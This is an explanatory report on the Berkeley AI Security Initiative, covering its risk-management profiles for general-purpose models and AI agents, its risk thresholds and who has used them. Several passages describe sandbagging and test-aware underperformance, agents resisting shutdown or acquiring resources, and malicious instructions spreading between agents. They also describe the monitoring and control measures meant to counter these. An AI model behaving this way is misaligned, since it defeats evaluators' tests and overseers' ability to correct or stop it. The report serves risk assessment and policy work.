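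In October 2025 the initiative held a public discussion of company risk thresholds and government red lines. CLTC's announcement lists Madkour and speakers from the AI Now Institute, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, The Future Society and the European Commission. AI Now is a prominent critic of technology companies' power and has a very different outlook from BERI's. No AI company had a speaker on the panel, even though company thresholds were half of the subject.

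The initiative can reasonably claim to be a neutral host, since it invites people who disagree and sometimes revises its work in response, but it takes positions in what it publishes. Raman and colleagues want developers and governments to "err on the side of safety" when the evidence is uncertain, a position some of their industry guests may not share. They acknowledge that participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations.

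Company money could create the opposite pressure, because Google and Meta, both donors to CLTC in 2023, develop the kind of models the initiative's guidance covers. But Google's pledge was mainly for cybersecurity clinics, and Meta was a partner in *Cybersecurity Futures 2030*, so neither donation is evidence that AI companies fund the initiative itself.

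## What has the initiative produced, and who has used it?

Since 2023 the initiative has mainly published guides to managing AI risks. Two are profiles that apply the NIST framework, one to general-purpose models and the other to AI agents. Two other papers address how much risk is too much. Outside researchers have used one of the profiles to assess a company, but most of the other evidence of use comes from CLTC itself.

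### The NIST framework and the general-purpose profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, including who is accountable for each risk. Map means identifying a system's risks in the setting where people will use it. Measure means testing and rating the system, and Manage means deciding whether to reduce a risk, avoid it or accept it. Each function contains numbered tasks. In Map 1.1, for example, an organisation documents a system's intended purposes and likely effects.

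Barrett and colleagues wrote their profile mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. Such a model has no single purpose or setting to map, and it may have abilities its developers did not plan. Other companies build products on it, so one flaw can spread to all those products. The profile goes through NIST's tasks in order, adds advice where these models need it, and marks eleven tasks as the minimum. Throughout, it applies the principle that whoever has the best information about a risk, or the best means of dealing with it, should take responsibility for it. For instance, a model's developer can examine its training data, but a hospital that buys a product built on the model usually can't.

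The initiative published version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The update gave more attention to risks such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It also drew on advice from NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI.

### One model, step by step

If a company had trained a language model to help students and researchers with chemistry and biology, five of the profile's tasks would help the company find out whether the model could also help someone make a weapon, and decide what to do about it.

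The company first lists foreseeable uses, including ones it never intended (Map 1.1). Barrett and colleagues include disinformation and help with weapons in their list of misuses to consider. The company also considers who might be hurt, from individual users to whole societies.

Next the company estimates how bad each harm could be (Map 5.1). Likelihood alone is a poor guide because an unlikely attack could still kill thousands of people, so the company needs a scale that includes severe and catastrophic harm. Features such as an ability to deceive people or act independently raise a model's rating, and several together may interact unpredictably. The company could also try to estimate deaths, which would at least show whether one scenario is many times worse than another.

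The company then tests the model (Measure 1.1). It brings in a red team, specialists who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and gives them both an early version and the final one, because later training can introduce new abilities or weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues quote the AI company Anthropic's guideline that experts need to spend 100 hours or more probing a model in one subject. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the red team should also check whether outsiders could retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company also keeps on its list any risks that nobody can yet measure.

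The results mean little without a limit to compare them with (Map 1.5). It makes sense to set the limit before testing, since a company that waits will be tempted to set it just above its model's score. The limit should reflect what society would accept as well as what the company would. For the most advanced models, Barrett and colleagues suggest leaving a margin between the limit and the worst plausible failure.

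Finally, the company should decide whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1), both at each major stage of investment and before release. Under NIST's framework, if catastrophic risks are present, work on the system "should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. Even if a model passes, a company that plans to publish its weights should release it in stages, because it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It can still withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers.

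The weak point in this procedure is that the company chooses the limit, and the profile contains no figure for how much help with a weapon is too much. A careless developer could complete all five tasks on paper and still release a dangerous model.

### How much risk is too much?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which a model's risk becomes intolerable. The initiative's February 2025 paper, by Raman and colleagues, was meant to help them and their governments do this. It defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values. The harm may result from deliberate misuse, a malfunction or an unintended chain of failures.

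The final version is broader than the November 2024 draft, with eight categories of risk ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. The wider scope makes some limits hard to apply. In the economic category, a model exceeds the limit if it can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate protection for the workers, such as a basic income, and large groups fall into poverty. A developer can't test for that outcome before release, and much of it depends on governments.

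For risks that evaluators can test, Raman and colleagues distinguish minimal from substantial increases. A minimal increase is large enough to detect. They say it should prompt further tests but not count as intolerable, because a company penalized for every detectable effect would have a reason not to look for one. They would set the limit at a substantial increase, which is more than detectable but below the severe level, at which a novice performs like an expert. This leaves a margin of safety in case tests miss abilities or users get around safeguards or train them away, as they can with almost any safeguard.

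One of their case studies gives numerical limits for how much a model may help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence would come from an uplift study, in which one group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using only the internet and another group also has the model. Experts then grade the plans. The model crosses the limit if it raises the estimated chance of success, or the accuracy or completeness of the plans, by at least 25 percentage points. If evaluators instead compare the volunteers with experts, the model crosses the limit if it gets them halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points.

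The choice of measure can change whether a model passes. Suppose the internet-only group scores 30 out of 100, the group with the chemistry model scores 48, and experts score 60. The model passes the first test because the gain of 18 points is below the limit of 25. It fails the second because 48 is above 45, the halfway point between 30 and 60. A company that wanted to release the model would have a reason to prefer the first test.

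These limits were stricter than Anthropic's at the time. A 25-point gain in accuracy roughly matched Anthropic's "yellow line", while a model reached the company's "red line" only if it raised non-experts to expert level. Raman and colleagues call their figures provisional. They relied on judgement because nobody has reliable estimates of how likely such attacks are.

An uplift study also depends on the model performing as well as it can, but a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. The paper therefore proposes treating a model's risk as intolerable if it can tell testing from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned. The researchers are less confident in this proposal and acknowledge its main flaw, which is that a sufficiently deceptive model could answer that test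 at random too.

### From abilities to probabilities

An uplift study measures only how much a model adds to someone's ability, but the resulting harm also depends on attackers and defences. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, whose title page lists the initiative as their affiliation. They compared the limits that AI companies had published for cyberattacks and found that most described a model's capabilities, with little connection to evidence about real threats. Many of the limits are also vaguely worded. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker, which two evaluators could interpret differently. Meta instead based its limits on outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company.

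Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it. A small invented example shows the idea. Suppose that 20 per cent of a fraudster's emails are convincing without AI and 60 per cent with it. People respond to 10 per cent of convincing emails and 2 per cent of clumsy ones. The overall response rates are then:

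- without AI, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%
- with AI, 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

AI has nearly doubled the fraudster's success rate. If better training then halves the share of people who respond to convincing emails, from 10 to 5 per cent, the success rate with AI falls to 3.8 per cent. That is close to the original rate without AI, even though the model is just as capable. A limit based only on capability would not account for this difference.

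Researchers can also revise any figure in the network when new evidence arrives, and they may have to do so often. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with few technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The paper applies the method to phishing but does not propose a single definitive limit. A network's results depend on the quality of its estimates, and a precise-looking answer can hide how uncertain those estimates are.

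### A profile for AI agents

The initiative's second profile, published in February 2026, covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, agents share many of the risks of other advanced AI, but their independence adds new ones. The hypothetical chemistry model could only give advice. If someone connected it to the internet and other software, it could carry out parts of a plan itself. Its developer would then have to assess the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach.

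PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that the 67-page profile grades agents from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and tight control over permissions. Several of the new risks arise when agents work together. One agent's error can become another's input, and a malicious instruction can spread between them like a computer worm. An agent that is safe alone may therefore be unsafe in a group, so developers should also test agents together. Humans may also lose control of an agent, for example if it resists being shut down or acquires resources to keep itself running.

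Many of the profile's controls restrict what an agent can do. Developers should give it access only to what its task requires, and a person should review high-stakes decisions. If people can't follow an agent's reasoning well enough, they should treat the agent as untrusted and confine it. Some controls create problems of their own. Detailed logs, for example, help investigators after an accident but can also become a form of surveillance, so the profile recommends recording only what is necessary and encrypting it.

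The initiative has no power to require any of these measures, although PPC Land writes that the profile "mandates" several of them. The profile also warns that agents take more resources to manage than general-purpose models do, and that competition may lead some companies to spend too little on managing agents.

### Who has used the work?

The first reports of outside use concern publications from 2023. Early that year, Newman published *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to the NIST framework for teams developing AI. According to the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future* (2023), NIST chose the taxonomy as one of a few outside works for its online resource centre. The OECD added the first version of the general-purpose profile to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Both claims come only from CLTC, but they are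 specific enough to check. A listing means that an institution thought a document worth recommending, but it doesn't show that anyone followed it. NIST also knew the researchers already, because Newman and Barrett had advised it on the framework.

CLTC's claims about adoption are weaker. Its annual report says that "several companies and government agencies" have built the taxonomy into their practices and that "numerous key stakeholders" have endorsed the profile, but it names none of them. In the same report, the centre's directors write that the initiative's research has informed "regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", although the framework is voluntary and therefore not regulation.

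State governments have worked with the initiative more directly. In early 2024 the initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab were interviewing Washington state employees about how they used generative AI and what guidance they wanted. The findings were to inform the state technology agency's guidelines for buying, using and assessing such tools. The project built on the initiative's earlier work with California's technology department. This account, too, comes only from CLTC, which wrote it before the project had produced its report. It is good evidence that Washington wanted advice, but it doesn't show whether the state followed the advice.

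The agent profile has the clearest independent use. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) set out to judge whether companies that deploy AI agents make society better or worse at coping when the agents fail. They sorted the profile's high-priority recommendations into 14 indicators and added two of their own, on how widely a company deploys its agents and on AI tools for defence, because the profile had little on either. None of the four researchers lists the initiative as an affiliation, though they share a funder with it, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

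They tried the method on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was best where safety suited the company's product strategy, as with verifying an agent's identity. It was weaker on emergency shutdown, remedies for people harmed and public reporting of incidents. The indicator for risk thresholds matched the most passages, 25, but firm limits were still among the gaps. Many of the riskiest uses triggered an internal notification rather than a ban.

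Simons and colleagues could see only what Microsoft had published, so Microsoft may have made some of the missing commitments privately. Their study shows that outsiders can use the initiative's guidance to judge a company that never agreed to it, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft follows the profile.

### Does voluntary guidance matter?

One objection to this work is that companies don't have to follow it and will skip the steps that cost them most. The gaps in Microsoft's documents fit this prediction, though one company isn't enough to establish a pattern. The initiative's researchers accept much of the objection. Raman and colleagues argue that industry can't set the limits alone, because companies, the public and different countries tolerate different risks. They cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51 and 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set such limits.

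Barrett and colleagues defend their profile as "soft law", meaning norms that companies have reasons to follow and that regulators can draw on when writing binding rules. They also published a guide that matches the profile's advice to parts of the European Union's AI Act and an ISO standard. The Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, who could use the profile to help meet them. Evaluators could use the profile to check whether a developer had followed good practice.

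The evidence for this defence is stronger for evaluators than for regulators. Simons and colleagues did part of what an auditor would do, without access to internal records. The guide to the AI Act is weaker evidence because it shows only that the profile and the law overlap, not that legislators borrowed from the initiative. In one case the EU influenced the initiative, when Raman and colleagues cited a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as one reason for widening the definition of intolerable risk.

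Version 1.1 of the general-purpose profile directed developers to the reporting duties that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set for the most capable models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same month the profile came out. This ended the legal duty to report test results, but the profile's advice on how to run the tests did not depend on that duty.
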